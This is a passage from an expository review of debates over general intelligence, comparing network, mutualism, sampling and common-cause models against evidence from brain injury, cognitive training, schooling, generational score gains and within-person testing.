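Several studies have found that networks fit intelligence test data better than models with g. In 2017, van der Maas and colleagues compared a network containing only statistically significant links with two factor models, one of them a hierarchical g model, on data from the third edition of the Wechsler adult test. The network fitted best. In *Extending Psychometric Network Analysis*, Kan, van der Maas and Levine (2019) reported a similar advantage for a network on the fourth edition, using scores from 1,800 people aged 16 to 89.

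*Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison with 1,112 Hungarians aged 12 to 90. The 15 subtests give 105 correlations. The factor model had g above five group factors, so it needed 20 loadings to describe the correlations, while the network used 72 links.

| | Model with g | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Loadings or links | 20 | 72 |
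| Degrees of freedom | 85 | 33 |
| χ² | 389.2 | 50.5 |
| RMSEA | .06 | .02 |
| AIC | 459.2 | 224.5 |
| Sample-size adjusted BIC | 523.5 | 384.4 |
| Ordinary BIC | 634.7 | 660.7 |

Lower values of χ² and the measures below it indicate better fit. The degrees of freedom are the number of correlations minus the number of loadings or links, so they show how far a model could have failed to fit the data. RMSEA adjusts its measure of misfit for them. The last three measures add a penalty to χ² for each parameter in a model, including 15 in both models for the spread of scores on each test.

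The network fits the data much more closely, but it has more than three times as many links as the model with g has loadings. A network with all 105 links would fit perfectly whatever had caused the correlations. Fit indices differ in how heavily they penalise the extra links. AIC adds 2 points per parameter and the adjusted BIC adds about 3.8, and both favour the network. Schmank and colleagues did not report the ordinary BIC, which adds about 7 points per parameter in a sample of this size. Calculated from their χ² values, it favours the model with g by 26 points.

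Schmank and colleagues also specified the factor model in advance but used the data to choose the network's links, which gave the network another advantage. For this reason, they warn against comparing the fit values directly, although they also describe the results as evidence against g. It would be fairer to choose the links in one sample and check them in another. Even then, a better fit for the network would count only against this particular arrangement of g and five group factors, and would not show that g is absent. If two subtests share something that their group factors do not cover, a network can add a link between them, while the factor model fits badly unless the analyst adds another parameter.

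### When a network and a factor are the same model

A fairer comparison of fit still could not settle the matter, because Marsman and Rhemtulla report that every statistical network model has an equivalent factor model, and vice versa. The wiring model provides a good example. Suppose that θ is the same for all pairs of nodes and that there is no bias towards mastery. To find how likely a pattern of mastered and unmastered nodes is, one adds up the weights with and without each link. A matching pair contributes θ + (1 − θ) = 1, and a mismatched pair contributes only 1 − θ. If a person has mastered m of N nodes, there are m(N − m) mismatched pairs, so

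probability of the pattern ∝ (1 − θ)^(m(N − m))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is a version of the Ising model, which physicists use to explain how the particles in a piece of iron line up to make a magnet. The mathematician Mark Kac found a way to rewrite the formula using a hidden variable. Each person has one value of this variable and masters each node independently of the others, with a probability that increases with the value. This is a form of the Rasch model, which test designers use to measure a single ability from right and wrong answers.

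A model with a general ability could therefore fit these simulated people's answers perfectly, even though no such ability caused them. If links are more likely within domains, the equivalent model has one general dimension and one for each domain, much like a bifactor model. Likewise, a network could fit real people's answers perfectly even if their scores all depend on a common cause.

Savi and colleagues reply that mathematically equivalent models need not be equally plausible as mechanisms. This is true, but showing that one is more plausible requires other evidence, such as signs that learning one thing helps people learn another. Simpson-Kent and colleagues likewise recommend judging models by how well they match a theory of what produced the data, as well as by fit.

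### Combining the explanations

In 2017, van der Maas and colleagues proposed a unified model because the rival explanations of the positive manifold could all be partly right. They started with the growth equations of mutualism, using separate nodes for fluid and crystallised abilities, and made three additions.

The first is the environment. William Dickens and James Flynn had argued that ability and environment can reinforce each other. For example, a child who is good at basketball gets better coaching and so improves further. In the unified model, a gain in one ability can lead to a better environment, which helps other abilities grow.

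The second addition to the model is sampling, which means that each test draws on several nodes. Van der Maas and colleagues include it because they doubt that anyone can make a test that measures only one ability. Sampling would explain why Raven's matrices, which require several abilities at once, have a high g loading.

The third is centrality, which means that some processes are more strongly connected to the rest of the network than others. Working memory is the main candidate for a central process. If it strongly affects most other abilities, it will correlate almost perfectly with g, even though g is only a summary of the whole network. In the Hungarian data, Schmank and colleagues found that the working memory and fluid reasoning tests were more central than the others. This fits the proposal, but a test can also be central because it is a good measure of a common cause.

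The combination is plausible, since the mechanisms are compatible and each explains something that the others explain poorly. However, van der Maas and colleagues did not estimate how much each mechanism contributes, and the network they fitted to the Wechsler data did not test the mechanisms separately. Like mutualism on its own, the unified model is flexible enough to fit almost any table of correlations. It also makes the disagreement with defenders of g partly one of degree. If working memory strengthened every other ability, and those abilities affected neither working memory nor one another, the network would be a one-factor model with working memory as the common cause.

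## Evidence from brain injury, training, schooling and generational change

The rival views of the positive manifold can all produce the same table of correlations, as the examples with bonds, helping effects and wired networks showed. A larger sample would not help decide between them, because it would only measure the same correlations more precisely. In *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, Protzko and Colom (2021) call this underdetermination, meaning that the data fit several theories equally well. They propose judging each theory by what it implies will happen when something changes.

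### What each view predicts

The views disagree first about what happens to a person's other abilities when one ability changes.

| View | Injury damages one ability in an adult | Training improves one ability | School teaches particular skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Other abilities stay the same, unless the injury also lowers g | Other abilities stay the same | Only those skills improve, unless schooling also raises g |
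| Bonds | Every test that uses the lost bonds gets worse | Every test that uses the strengthened bonds improves at once | Tests improve if they use the bonds that lessons strengthen |
| Process overlap | Loss of an executive process harms many tests, loss of a verbal or spatial process only a few | Executive training helps many tests, verbal or spatial training only a few | Gains spread widely only if lessons improve executive processes |
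| Mutualism and the wiring model | Other abilities decline a little, if abilities still support one another in adulthood | Other abilities improve later, by a smaller amount | Those skills improve first and others follow |

If g itself changed, scores on each test should change in proportion to the test's g loading. For example, if g rose by half a standard deviation, scores on tests with loadings of .8, .7, .6 and .5 would rise by .40, .35, .30 and .25 standard deviations.

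Bonds can produce this pattern too. Suppose an injury weakens a random tenth of the 10,000 bonds in the earlier example, each by a small amount d. The four tests use 6,400, 4,900, 3,600 and 2,500 bonds, so their scores fall by 640d, 490d, 360d and 250d points. The standard deviations of the scores are 80, 70, 60 and 50, so the losses are 8d, 7d, 6d and 5d standard deviations, in the same ratio as the loadings. A change that affects the whole mind can therefore produce the same pattern under either theory, so only a narrow change can distinguish bonds from g.

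Mutualism predicts that a change in one ability will affect the others less than one might expect. In the example with sixteen processes, each final level was proportional to 1.2 times the process's own limit plus .2 times each of the other limits. Lowering one process's limit therefore lowers every other process by a sixth as much as the process itself. An injury that lowered one ability by the equivalent of 15 IQ points would eventually lower each of the rest by 2.5 points, which a small study could easily miss.

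### Brain injury

The best-known argument against a single all-purpose ability rests on double dissociation, which occurs when one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another shows the reverse. Kovacs and Conway cite double dissociations between verbal and spatial abilities, and between fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge. Some developmental disorders also impair spatial abilities and spare certain verbal skills, while others have the opposite effect. Kovacs and Conway imagine a man who excels at both vocabulary and mental rotation. If he used the same general ability for both, damage to one part of his brain could not impair only one of them.

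A defender of g can reply that only specific abilities dissociate, so an injury could lower the specific part of a score without affecting g. This reply suits Jensen's theory especially well, since an injury in one place need not slow the neurons elsewhere. Kovacs and Conway consider the neurological evidence hard to dismiss in this way, because it seems to leave no place in the brain for general intelligence. But general intelligence would not need its own place if it were a property of neurons throughout the brain. Double dissociation refutes the idea that people solve every kind of test with one ability alone, but not the idea of a common cause that works alongside specific abilities.

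Evidence that g depends on particular brain areas is harder to reconcile with Jensen's theory. In 2010 Jan Gläscher and colleagues mapped the brain injuries of 241 patients and compared them with a g factor derived from the Wechsler adult test. Lower g was associated with damage to a limited set of frontal and parietal areas, mainly on the left, and to the white matter connecting them. In 2012 Aron Barbey and colleagues reported a similar network in 182 American veterans with penetrating head injuries from the Vietnam War. Damage to much the same areas was also associated with poor scores on tests of executive function. If g were a property of all nervous tissue equally, the size of an injury should matter more than its location.

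*Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026) separated g from specific abilities in 473 patients, using up to 23 tests per person. A bifactor model, which includes g, fitted better than a model in which abilities such as language and memory were correlated without a general factor. The maps of damage for the separate abilities were also less alike in the bifactor model, as one would expect after removing what the scores had in common. Low g was associated with damage near the junction of the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, and with broken connections across the left hemisphere.

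These maps do not show that g is a single thing located there. Damage to this part of the left hemisphere often impairs language, and a patient who struggles to understand instructions may do badly on every kind of test. An injury can also destroy several neighbouring systems at once, or cut a bundle of fibres that many separate abilities use. Both Gläscher's study and the new one drew on a patient registry at the University of Iowa, so they are not fully independent. Sozer and colleagues tested people only after their injuries, so the scores also include earlier differences between people, which they could adjust for only roughly, by age and education.

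Frontal injuries provide a more specific test. *Binet's Error* describes a paradox that motivated John Duncan's research. Psychologists often regarded the frontal lobes as the seat of intelligence, yet frontal damage often left a patient's IQ unchanged. Duncan argued that IQ tests measure acquired knowledge as well as fluid reasoning, and that frontal damage mainly harms the reasoning. In 1995 he and his colleagues described three frontal patients with high Wechsler IQs who scored more than 20 points lower on a test of fluid reasoning.

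In 2010 Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues extended this to 80 patients. They measured how much of each injury fell within the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active during difficult tasks in many domains (*Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions*). More damage there predicted a greater loss of fluid reasoning, after the researchers adjusted for estimated ability before the injury. A 2018 reanalysis of the same patients compared this network with the regions that specialise in language. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted loss of fluid reasoning but not of verbal fluency, and damage to the language regions predicted loss of verbal fluency but not of fluid reasoning.

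Process overlap theory predicts this if the network carries out executive processes. It also fits a common cause, provided that the cause is fluid reasoning. Neither explanation is complete. According to *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, studies of patients with frontal lesions, Parkinson's disease and frontotemporal dementia found that loss of fluid reasoning fully explained their poor results on some executive tests, such as sorting cards by a changing rule. It did not explain their difficulty with multitasking tests, which require keeping a main goal in mind while dealing with smaller ones. Frontal damage therefore seems to harm both something that many tests share and some more specific processes.

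Protzko and Colom argue that injuries to a small area of the cortex cause local rather than global deficits, so a theory of intelligence must allow one ability to fall while the others stay the same. Hierarchical and bifactor models meet this requirement, as does one version of Thomson's bonds model, but mutualism, network models, investment theory and process sampling do not.

Their verdict is convincing against any theory in which adult abilities depend strongly on one another. It also supports the earlier objection to Thomson's pool, if the bonds that each test uses are scattered at random through the brain. It is less convincing against mutualism with weak effects. Detecting a loss of 2.5 points in the undamaged abilities would require a patient's scores from before the injury and from years afterwards. Abilities might also strengthen one another only while they are growing, so that an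 adult injury would have no wider effect. Injuries in early childhood would be a better test, although a young brain can reorganise itself after damage.

### Training

In training experiments, researchers can assign people at random and test them beforehand. Near transfer is improvement on tasks similar to the trained one, and far transfer is improvement on quite different tasks. Researchers have studied working memory the most because it correlates highly with fluid reasoning. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practice at a demanding memory task, the dual n-back, improved scores on reasoning tests, but later experiments with better controls often failed to repeat the result.

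In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined 145 comparisons of working memory training from 87 publications. The training improved performance on other working memory tests. It did not reliably improve non-verbal reasoning, verbal ability, reading comprehension or arithmetic when the control group had also done some kind of training. Gains in these abilities were no larger in studies where working memory improved more. In 2010 Adrian Owen and colleagues had reported that 11,430 people who trained online for six weeks improved at the games they practised, but not at untrained tasks, even closely related ones.

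If g is a common cause of test scores, we should expect this pattern, because training a specific skill would not change g. In a mailing-list comment on *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, the writer Gwern argues that if damaging working memory does not lower g, improving it should not raise g either. The inference is reasonable, but its premise is uncertain, because damage to the multiple-demand network, which supports working memory, does lower scores on reasoning tests of a kind that has high g loadings.

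The results are awkward for process overlap theory, since strengthening the executive processes that working memory and reasoning tests share should improve scores on both. Its defenders can say that trainees learned tricks for remembering lists and did not strengthen any executive process. This may well be true, but the theory defines these processes so vaguely that its defenders could say the same whenever training fails to improve reasoning.

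The training results are also compatible with mutualism. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that transfer is often weak and limited to related abilities, and they count it as an advantage that their model needs only weak and sparse effects. Six weeks is a short time for one ability to help another grow, particularly in adults. The training results rule out large, rapid benefits from one ability to another, but not the small, slow benefits in children that the model relies on.

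### Schooling

School is a much larger intervention than a few weeks of games, and it does raise test scores. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds one to five IQ points, depending on the research design. Some of the studies used changes in the school-leaving age, so the effect is unlikely to arise only because brighter children stay at school longer.

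A higher IQ score could mean higher g or better results on a few subtests. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Deary tried to distinguish the two in 2015, using 1,091 members of the Lothian Birth Cohort 1936. The participants had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and ten varied tests at about 70. The researchers held the age-11 score constant and compared three models. In one, education affected the later tests only through g. In another, it affected both g and some individual tests. The third model, in which education affected individual tests directly and had no effect on g, fitted best.

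Two years earlier, Ritchie, Deary and others had found that people with more education had higher IQs in old age but were not faster on simple processing tests such as reaction time. This fits Jensen's view, since school would teach useful skills without changing the speed of neurons. However, both studies are observational, so people who stayed at school may have differed in motivation or family background in ways that the age-11 score did not capture. Nearly sixty years also passed between the two rounds of testing.

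The 2015 result also creates a problem for mutualism. If skills learned at school helped other abilities to grow, the benefits should have spread by age 70 and looked at least partly like a rise in g. The spread might have been too small to detect in about a thousand people, or school might have improved skills that help few other abilities.

One randomised trial, the Infant Health and Development Program, did appear to raise g. It gave premature American children home visits and intensive day care up to the age of three. In 2016 Protzko analysed data from 985 of the children and found that the programme had raised their general factor at three, but that the gain had disappeared by five. So g can respond to the environment, at least for a time. The later loss is equally consistent with mutualism, in which a head start does not affect final levels, and with a common cause that depends on a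 child's current surroundings.

### Gains between generations

Average scores on intelligence tests rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that puts the average gain at three IQ points a decade, with gains of three to four points in fluid reasoning and two points in acquired knowledge. More recently the gains have slowed, and in some countries scores have fallen.

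Kovacs and Conway use the uneven gains as evidence against a general ability. They cite Flynn's figures of up to 15 points per generation on Raven's matrices but only two or three points in half a century on tests such as vocabulary and mental arithmetic. The meta-analysis suggests a smaller contrast, but the gains differ in both sources. If a rise in g fully explained the gains, vocabulary scores should have risen at least as much as scores on Raven's matrices, since vocabulary's g loading is usually as high or higher.

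In 2013 Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier combined earlier studies and found a correlation of about −.38 between subtests' g loadings and their gains between generations. *Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g* lists several other studies that found a negative relation and one, by Roberto Colom and colleagues in 2001, that did not. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues used a stricter method, testing five data sets for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same ability get the same expected scores in each generation. None of the five passed, so higher ability could not account for all the gains.

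Score changes between generations can depend on the content of the questions. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, describe a reported fall in French scores between 1999 and 2009 that disappeared on reanalysis, because some items had become harder for reasons unrelated to ability.

The most detailed recent test, *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026), used data from 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, who took three editions of the Wechsler children's test between 1957 and 1999, at ages from 7 to 15. The researchers first assumed that all the gains came through g and estimated a rise of 3.1 points a decade. They then allowed one subtest at a time to rise by more or less than its loading implied, and eight of the eleven did. Coding, a speed test in which children match symbols, gained 3.25 points a decade more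 than expected, and vocabulary gained 3.25 less. Verbal subtests generally gained less than expected, and non-verbal ones gained more.

The gains were therefore not only in g, but g may still have risen, since the deviations were modest and some of the rise was common to the whole battery. The model also fitted poorly, scoring about .62 on an index where researchers usually look for .95. Giangrande and colleagues attribute the poor fit partly to using a single factor when verbal and non-verbal subtests form separate groups. They reject the claim that gains outside g are "hollow", noting that nobody dismisses the harm from iodine deficiency even though its effects do not follow g loadings.

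Uneven gains do little to settle the dispute over causes, because all three theories can explain them. A defender of g can attribute them to specific abilities, and a sampling theorist can attribute them to the bonds that modern life exercises. Mutualism can explain them because, in its model, a gain in one ability raises the others only slightly. In the sixteen-process example, a 15-point gain in reasoning would raise vocabulary by only 2.5 points if nothing else changed.

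### Whether the manifold is weakening

Some researchers have asked whether scores on different cognitive tests correlate less strongly than they used to. Oberleiter and colleagues use the decathlon to explain why this might happen. Good all-round athletes tend to do well in every event, but if athletes begin to specialise, their results in one event become a weaker predictor of their results in another. Modern work may similarly reward mental specialisation, which would weaken the correlations between tests.

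*Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* compared 1,392 Austrians tested around 2005, 2011 and 2018. Scores rose on every part of the test, while an index of the strength of a single factor fell from .908 to .901 to .892. The margins of error overlapped, so the decline was not statistically significant, and the 2005 group did not represent the population in age and sex. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) found clearer evidence of a decline in two representative German-speaking samples totalling 1,267 people. Between 2005 and 2024, scores on all six subtests rose by .18 to 1.24 standard deviations, while the strength of the single factor fell by .037 to .066.

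Oberleiter and colleagues then looked at 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers whom the military selected between 1992 and 2016. Scores rose on most subtests, but the strength of the manifold showed no consistent change. The researchers suggest that such people were already specialised, but the data are too limited to establish this. The number of subtests fell from twelve to three over the period, some analyses failed because a year had too few people, and selection reduces the variation in scores, which makes changes in correlations hard to detect. The researchers also could not check measurement invariance, and they warn against trusting the size of the largest gains, such as an improbable 24 points a decade in verbal arithmetic.

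A weaker manifold could reflect a less varied population rather than more specialised people. In the 2024 study, people with low scores gained the most, which may have reduced the variation. Suppose two tests each load .70 on g and correlate .49. If the variance of g falls by 20% and nothing else changes, the correlation drops to .43. Giangrande and colleagues add that one cannot tell from the strength of the correlations whether average g has risen or fallen, because that strength also depends on loadings and on the variance specific to each test. Each view can explain a decline, just as it can explain the correlations themselves: g could vary less, tests could share fewer bonds, or abilities could help one another less.

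### Which predictions failed, and what could decide

The evidence is enough to reject the simplest version of each view. Double dissociations rule out a single ability that alone determines performance on every test, and local injuries rule out a pool of bonds scattered at random through the brain. The failure of far transfer rules out the idea that improving one ability in adults quickly and strongly improves others. Schooling and the Flynn effect show that test scores can rise substantially in ways that g loadings do not predict, so g is at most one of the causes of high scores.

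The more elaborate versions survive partly because they can fit almost any result. A bifactor model can describe any set of gains and losses as a mixture of changes in g, group factors and single tests. The unified network model can also fit any such set, as can Thomson's bonds if the theorist chooses the clusters after seeing the results. Of the surviving views, a common cause working alongside separate specific abilities fits the results from adult injuries and training with the fewest extra assumptions. But its successful predictions are mostly that abilities other than the one damaged or trained will not change, and a small study will tend to find no change whether or not the theory is right.

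A better experiment would improve one ability in children and track their other abilities for years. It would randomly assign children to a long vocabulary programme, spatial training, or an equally engaging activity. It would measure each ability with several tests that the training had not covered, to show that the ability itself had improved and not just skill at one task. If the abilities had a common cause, the untrained ones would never benefit. Under sampling theory, they would benefit immediately, to the extent that they share processes with the trained one. Under mutualism, they would benefit little at first and more as the children grew.

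The existing trial, in which a reading programme also raised mathematics scores, is a step in this direction. But children have to read mathematics questions, so overlap between the skills tested could explain the result just as well as mutual help between abilities. A decisive trial would also have to be large. If training raised one ability by half a standard deviation and a sixth of the gain spread to another, the untrained ability would rise by only .083 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this on a single test, researchers would need about 2,260 children in each group, or about 800 if they adjusted for an earlier score that correlated .8 with the later one.

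## Whether differences between people reveal an ability inside each person

Studies of injury and training follow changes in individual people, but g comes from comparing people with one another. If a common cause explains the positive manifold, it explains why some people do better than others, but not necessarily how any one person solves a problem. Van der Maas and colleagues give the example of chess, where the amount of training accounts for differences between players but explains almost nothing about how people play.

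### What a g score means for one person

Kovacs and Conway compare two statements about a man called John. The first is that John used his general intelligence on both a vocabulary test and a mental rotation test. The second is that if John does better than most people on vocabulary, he will probably do better than most on mental rotation too. The positive manifold supports only the second, which could be true even if John used entirely separate abilities for the two tests.

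They also imagine the last survivor of a meteor collision with Earth. This person would still have mental abilities and limitations, but would not have g, because no differences between people would remain to summarise. Jensen had made a similar distinction, writing that one could discover a process by observing one person, but a factor only by observing several.

*What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) explains that a person's g score is relative to a population. Suppose John scores 1 on a g scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores follow a normal curve, his score means only that he scores higher than 84% of the population. It could fall to 0 because something damaged his brain, but it could also fall to 0 if the population's average rose by one standard deviation while John stayed the same and answered as many questions correctly as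 before.

The survivor argument shows that a g score is a position in a group, but not that John has no general ability. If he were the last person alive, he would also lose his rank in height, but he would be just as tall. The argument therefore depends on whether a g score, like a rank in height, is based on something that each person has.

### Whether g is like height

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The theoretical status of latent variables*, argue that nobody has shown that differences between people reveal an ability inside each person. By contrast, we can define height without comparing people, by laying measuring rods end to end. We also know how to change it. Platform shoes would have let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller person. Height therefore means the same thing whether we compare Einstein with other people or with himself at another time.

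The evidence for g supports only the claim that a different person with a lower g would have scored lower than Einstein. It does not show that Einstein himself would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent. Suppose Einstein is asked to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence is not one of these steps. Two people with the same g may also fail the same question for different reasons, one because he forgets a series of patterns and the other because he cannot picture a rotation. In a set of thermometers, by contrast, the same physical process produces every reading.

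Borsboom and his co-authors accept that differences in g could cause differences in test scores between people, but they object to treating g as a cause inside each person. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replied that a cause in a population must also be a cause in at least one of its members. In his 2015 comment, Borsboom answered with a cycling example. Vincenzo Nibali wore the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first. He would not have worn it if he had finished second, which could have happened simply because someone else rode faster.

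This answer makes a purely between-person cause logically possible, though Borsboom found the idea unsatisfying. If g were such a cause, the search for genes for intelligence, for example, would make little sense, because the researchers want to know how those genes affect a brain. Most defenders of g mean that raising a person's g would raise that person's scores, which is closer to Weinberger's view. But correlations across people do not establish that claim.

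### When the two structures match

Between-person structure is how scores vary together across people at one time, while within-person structure is how they vary together in one person over time. The two match under a condition called ergodicity, which the psychologist Peter Molenaar borrowed from physics. In an ideal gas, following one molecule for long enough gives the same statistics as observing all the molecules at one moment. For people, ergodicity requires that everyone follow the same process, with the same average and pattern of variation, and that the process stay stable over time.

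A small example shows how much the structures can differ. Three people take a memory test and a speed test on each of three days. Each cell gives the memory score, then the speed score.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 8, 13 | 10, 13 | 12, 10 |
| Person B | 18, 17 | 20, 17 | 22, 14 |
| Person C | 22, 27 | 24, 27 | 26, 24 |

Memory and speed scores correlate .88 across the three people on each day, but −.87 within each person over the three days. This could happen if some people are better at both tests, but each person has limited effort and does worse on one test when concentrating on the other. Person A tends to score lower on speed on days when A scores higher on memory, which is the opposite of what someone would predict from the between-person correlation.

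In general, each score is the sum of a person's lasting level and a temporary deviation from it. If the deviations are unrelated to the levels, then

covariance across people on one day = covariance of lasting levels + average covariance within people

Suppose people's lasting levels on two tests have a standard deviation of 10 and correlate .80, while their daily deviations from those levels have a standard deviation of 5 and correlate −.60. The covariances are 80 and −15, and the variance of each test is 100 + 25 = 125. The correlation across people on one day is therefore (80 − 15)/125 = .52. It is positive because the lasting differences between people are large, even though each person's two scores tend to move in opposite directions from day to day.

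The equation also shows why Molenaar's condition is so strict. The first term on the right disappears only if everyone has the same lasting level. Any theory in which people have lasting differences in ability, including every theory of g, therefore implies that test scores are not ergodic. Showing that the condition fails is easy, so measuring how much the two structures differ is more informative.

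The structure of abilities could differ greatly from person to person without anyone noticing. Borsboom and his co-authors describe simulations in which Molenaar and colleagues gave each simulated person a different structure, with one factor for some people, two for others, and so on. When the researchers analysed everyone's scores from a single occasion, a model with only one or two factors fitted excellently, although most of the people had a different structure.

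### A hundred days of testing

*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) reports this comparison in real people. In Berlin, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 did the same nine tasks in about 100 daily sessions over a little more than six months. Three tasks measured perceptual speed (deciding quickly whether two items were identical), three measured episodic memory (recalling lists, pairs and positions) and three measured working memory. The researchers calculated each person's correlations between tasks across the sessions and compared them with correlations across people from tests before the daily sessions began.

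They compared tables of correlations using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much information is lost when one table stands in for another and is zero for identical tables. The average divergence between a person's own table and the matching between-person table was 5.90. If everyone had shared the between-person structure, chance alone would have produced a divergence of about .85, and none of the 101 people had a divergence that low. For scale, the between-person table had a divergence of 11.36 from a table in which all three abilities were the same. People's own tables also diverged from one another, by 6.84 on average.

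Schmiedek and colleagues then looked for g. They calculated an index that equals 3 if all nine tasks load equally on the first factor, and falls if the loadings are uneven or some are negative. They also fitted a hierarchical model to the average between-person and average within-person tables. They repeated the within-person analyses after removing gradual trends such as improvement with practice.

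| | Between people | Within people | Within people, trends removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of an even general factor (maximum 3) | 2.93 | 2.08 | 1.06 |
| Loading of working memory on g | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Loading of episodic memory on g | .54 | .71 | .82 |
| Loading of perceptual speed on g | .27 | .55 | −.06 |

The index shows a factor that covers all nine tasks evenly when people are compared with each other, but unevenly within a typical person. Much of the factor within a person came from practice, which improved performance on many tasks over the same months. With these trends removed, a person who was unusually quick on a given day was no more likely to remember well that day. The researchers also used the correlations between people to predict each person's ups and downs on one task from the other eight. For almost all the tasks, the predictions were no more accurate than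 guessing the person's own average.

The average within-person table looks more like the usual hierarchy than most individuals' tables do, and working memory is inseparable from g in all three columns. A process that limits performance on many tasks may therefore also operate within people. Schmiedek and colleagues suggest that individual strategies and preferences obscure it. For example, on a stressful day someone may keep up their effort on favourite tasks but try less hard on the others.

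Some of the divergence may come from changes in the tasks. Working memory correlated .82 to .96 with a separate reasoning test before the daily sessions, depending on how fast the items appeared, but only .50 to .68 afterwards. The between-person table also shifted by 4.15 on the same measure of divergence, which makes 5.90 less striking. But the within-person tables were even further from the later between-person table, so practice does not account for the mismatch. The sample was also small and young, and the tasks did not include vocabulary or other tests of knowledge.

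Few researchers have collected data like these. According to *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise*, research on intelligence still relies on comparing people's scores from a single occasion.

### Children followed over months and years

Daily fluctuations in adults may differ from the changes that build abilities in childhood. *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of Greek-speaking children. In two, the researchers tested the children twice and generated eight further rounds by computer, so those eight rounds are not evidence about real development. The other two studies used only real test results. One tested 313 children in Cyprus once a year for three years. The other gave 155 younger children 30 sessions of attention training, about two weeks apart, and tested a wider range of abilities at the first,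 fifteenth and last sessions.

| Children's age at the start | Tests | Average correlation between children | Average correlation within a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 11 | Nine tasks, 3 times | .13 | .03 |
| 5 to 7 | Wider range of abilities, 3 times | .39 | .03 |
| 5 to 7 | Three attention tasks, 30 times | .72 | .46 |

The within-child correlations were lower in every case. Scores on the attention tasks still rose and fell together within a child, as might be expected, since the tasks were similar and the children were practising them at the same time. After the researchers removed the shared effects of each session, steady improvement, and carry-over from one session to the next, the correlation of .46 fell to about .25.

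In the three-year study, differences between children in g were stable, with scores two years apart correlating above .7. But children who gained more than expected in one ability during the first year were no more likely to do so in the second, with correlations between −.06 and 0. The researchers also found no reliable effect of one ability on later levels of another, so this sample doesn't support mutualism either.

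In the first three studies, a child's g at the start was also almost unrelated to how much the child advanced afterwards, with correlations from .05 to .12. The method partly guarantees this result, because Demetriou and colleagues measured advancement after adjusting each score for its starting value, and g is a weighted sum of those starting values.

Measurement error is a more general problem. It matters little when people differ a great deal, but it can hide small changes within one person. Suppose that on each of two tests, lasting differences between people have a variance of 80, changes within a person have a variance of 5, and error has a variance of 20, and that the real correlation is .60 both for the lasting differences and for the changes. The measured correlation will be .60 × 85/105 = .49 across people, but only .60 × 5/25 = .12 within a person. Demetriou and colleagues acknowledge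 that several of their measures of change were unreliable, so the correlations of .03 probably understate how far the children's abilities changed together. The Berlin study is stronger on this point, because its researchers had already shown that the daily fluctuations were reliable.

### Whether a common cause has to vary within a person

A defender of g can accept all these results, as a comparison with car engines shows. Cars with more powerful engines tend to accelerate faster and climb hills better, so tests of many different cars would show a general factor. In any one car, the engine's power stays the same from day to day, while the car's performance varies with the load, the tyres and the weather. A hundred days of tests on one car would therefore show little sign of a general factor, even though the engine inside it affects everything it does.

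The efficiency of a person's brain could work the same way. Schmiedek and colleagues themselves note that gene variants differ between people but not within them. Jensen's theory, in which g is a source of differences and not a mental process, even leads us to expect a weak general factor in daily scores. It can also accommodate Einstein's number series, because efficiency could affect how well each step in solving a problem goes without being one of the steps, just as power is not a step in driving up a hill.

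This reply rebuts the claim that within-person studies refute a common cause, but it does not justify inferring an ability inside each person from the positive manifold. We know about engines because we can open the bonnet and measure one car's power without reference to other cars. Nobody has found a corresponding property of the brain that accounts for most of g. The reply also depends on the same property mattering in everyone. If one person has a high g because of fast processing and another because of a good working memory, the factor would rank both correctly without measuring any one thing they share.

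Even if brain efficiency is constant from one day to the next, it may change between the ages of 40 and 80. If the reply is right, abilities should decline together when efficiency declines. In 2019 Elliot Tucker-Drob and colleagues combined 22 data sets covering more than 30,000 adults, and found that about 60% of the variance in how much people's abilities changed was shared across abilities. This is the best support for the reply, although it is again a comparison between people, showing that those who lose more of one ability tend to lose more of the others. Ageing also affects many parts of the brain at once, so a shared decline need not have a single cause. To show that g corresponds to one property inside each person, researchers would have to measure that property in individuals and find that a change in it shifts all of a person's scores.

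## General factors within and across animal species

Researchers look for general factors among animals in two ways. Some give several tests to many animals of one species and ask whether those that do well on one tend to do well on the rest, as Spearman did with schoolchildren. Others compare species and ask whether some do better than others on nearly every test. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, call the within-species factor g and the cross-species factor G. Only G could rank species, and finding g within every species would not show that G exists.

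### Why neither factor implies the other

Suppose animals of three species take a maze test and a colour test. The table gives two possible sets of species averages, with the maze score first.

| | Species A | Species B | Species C |
|---|---|---|---|
| G without g | 10, 10 | 20, 20 | 30, 30 |
| g without G | 10, 30 | 20, 20 | 30, 10 |

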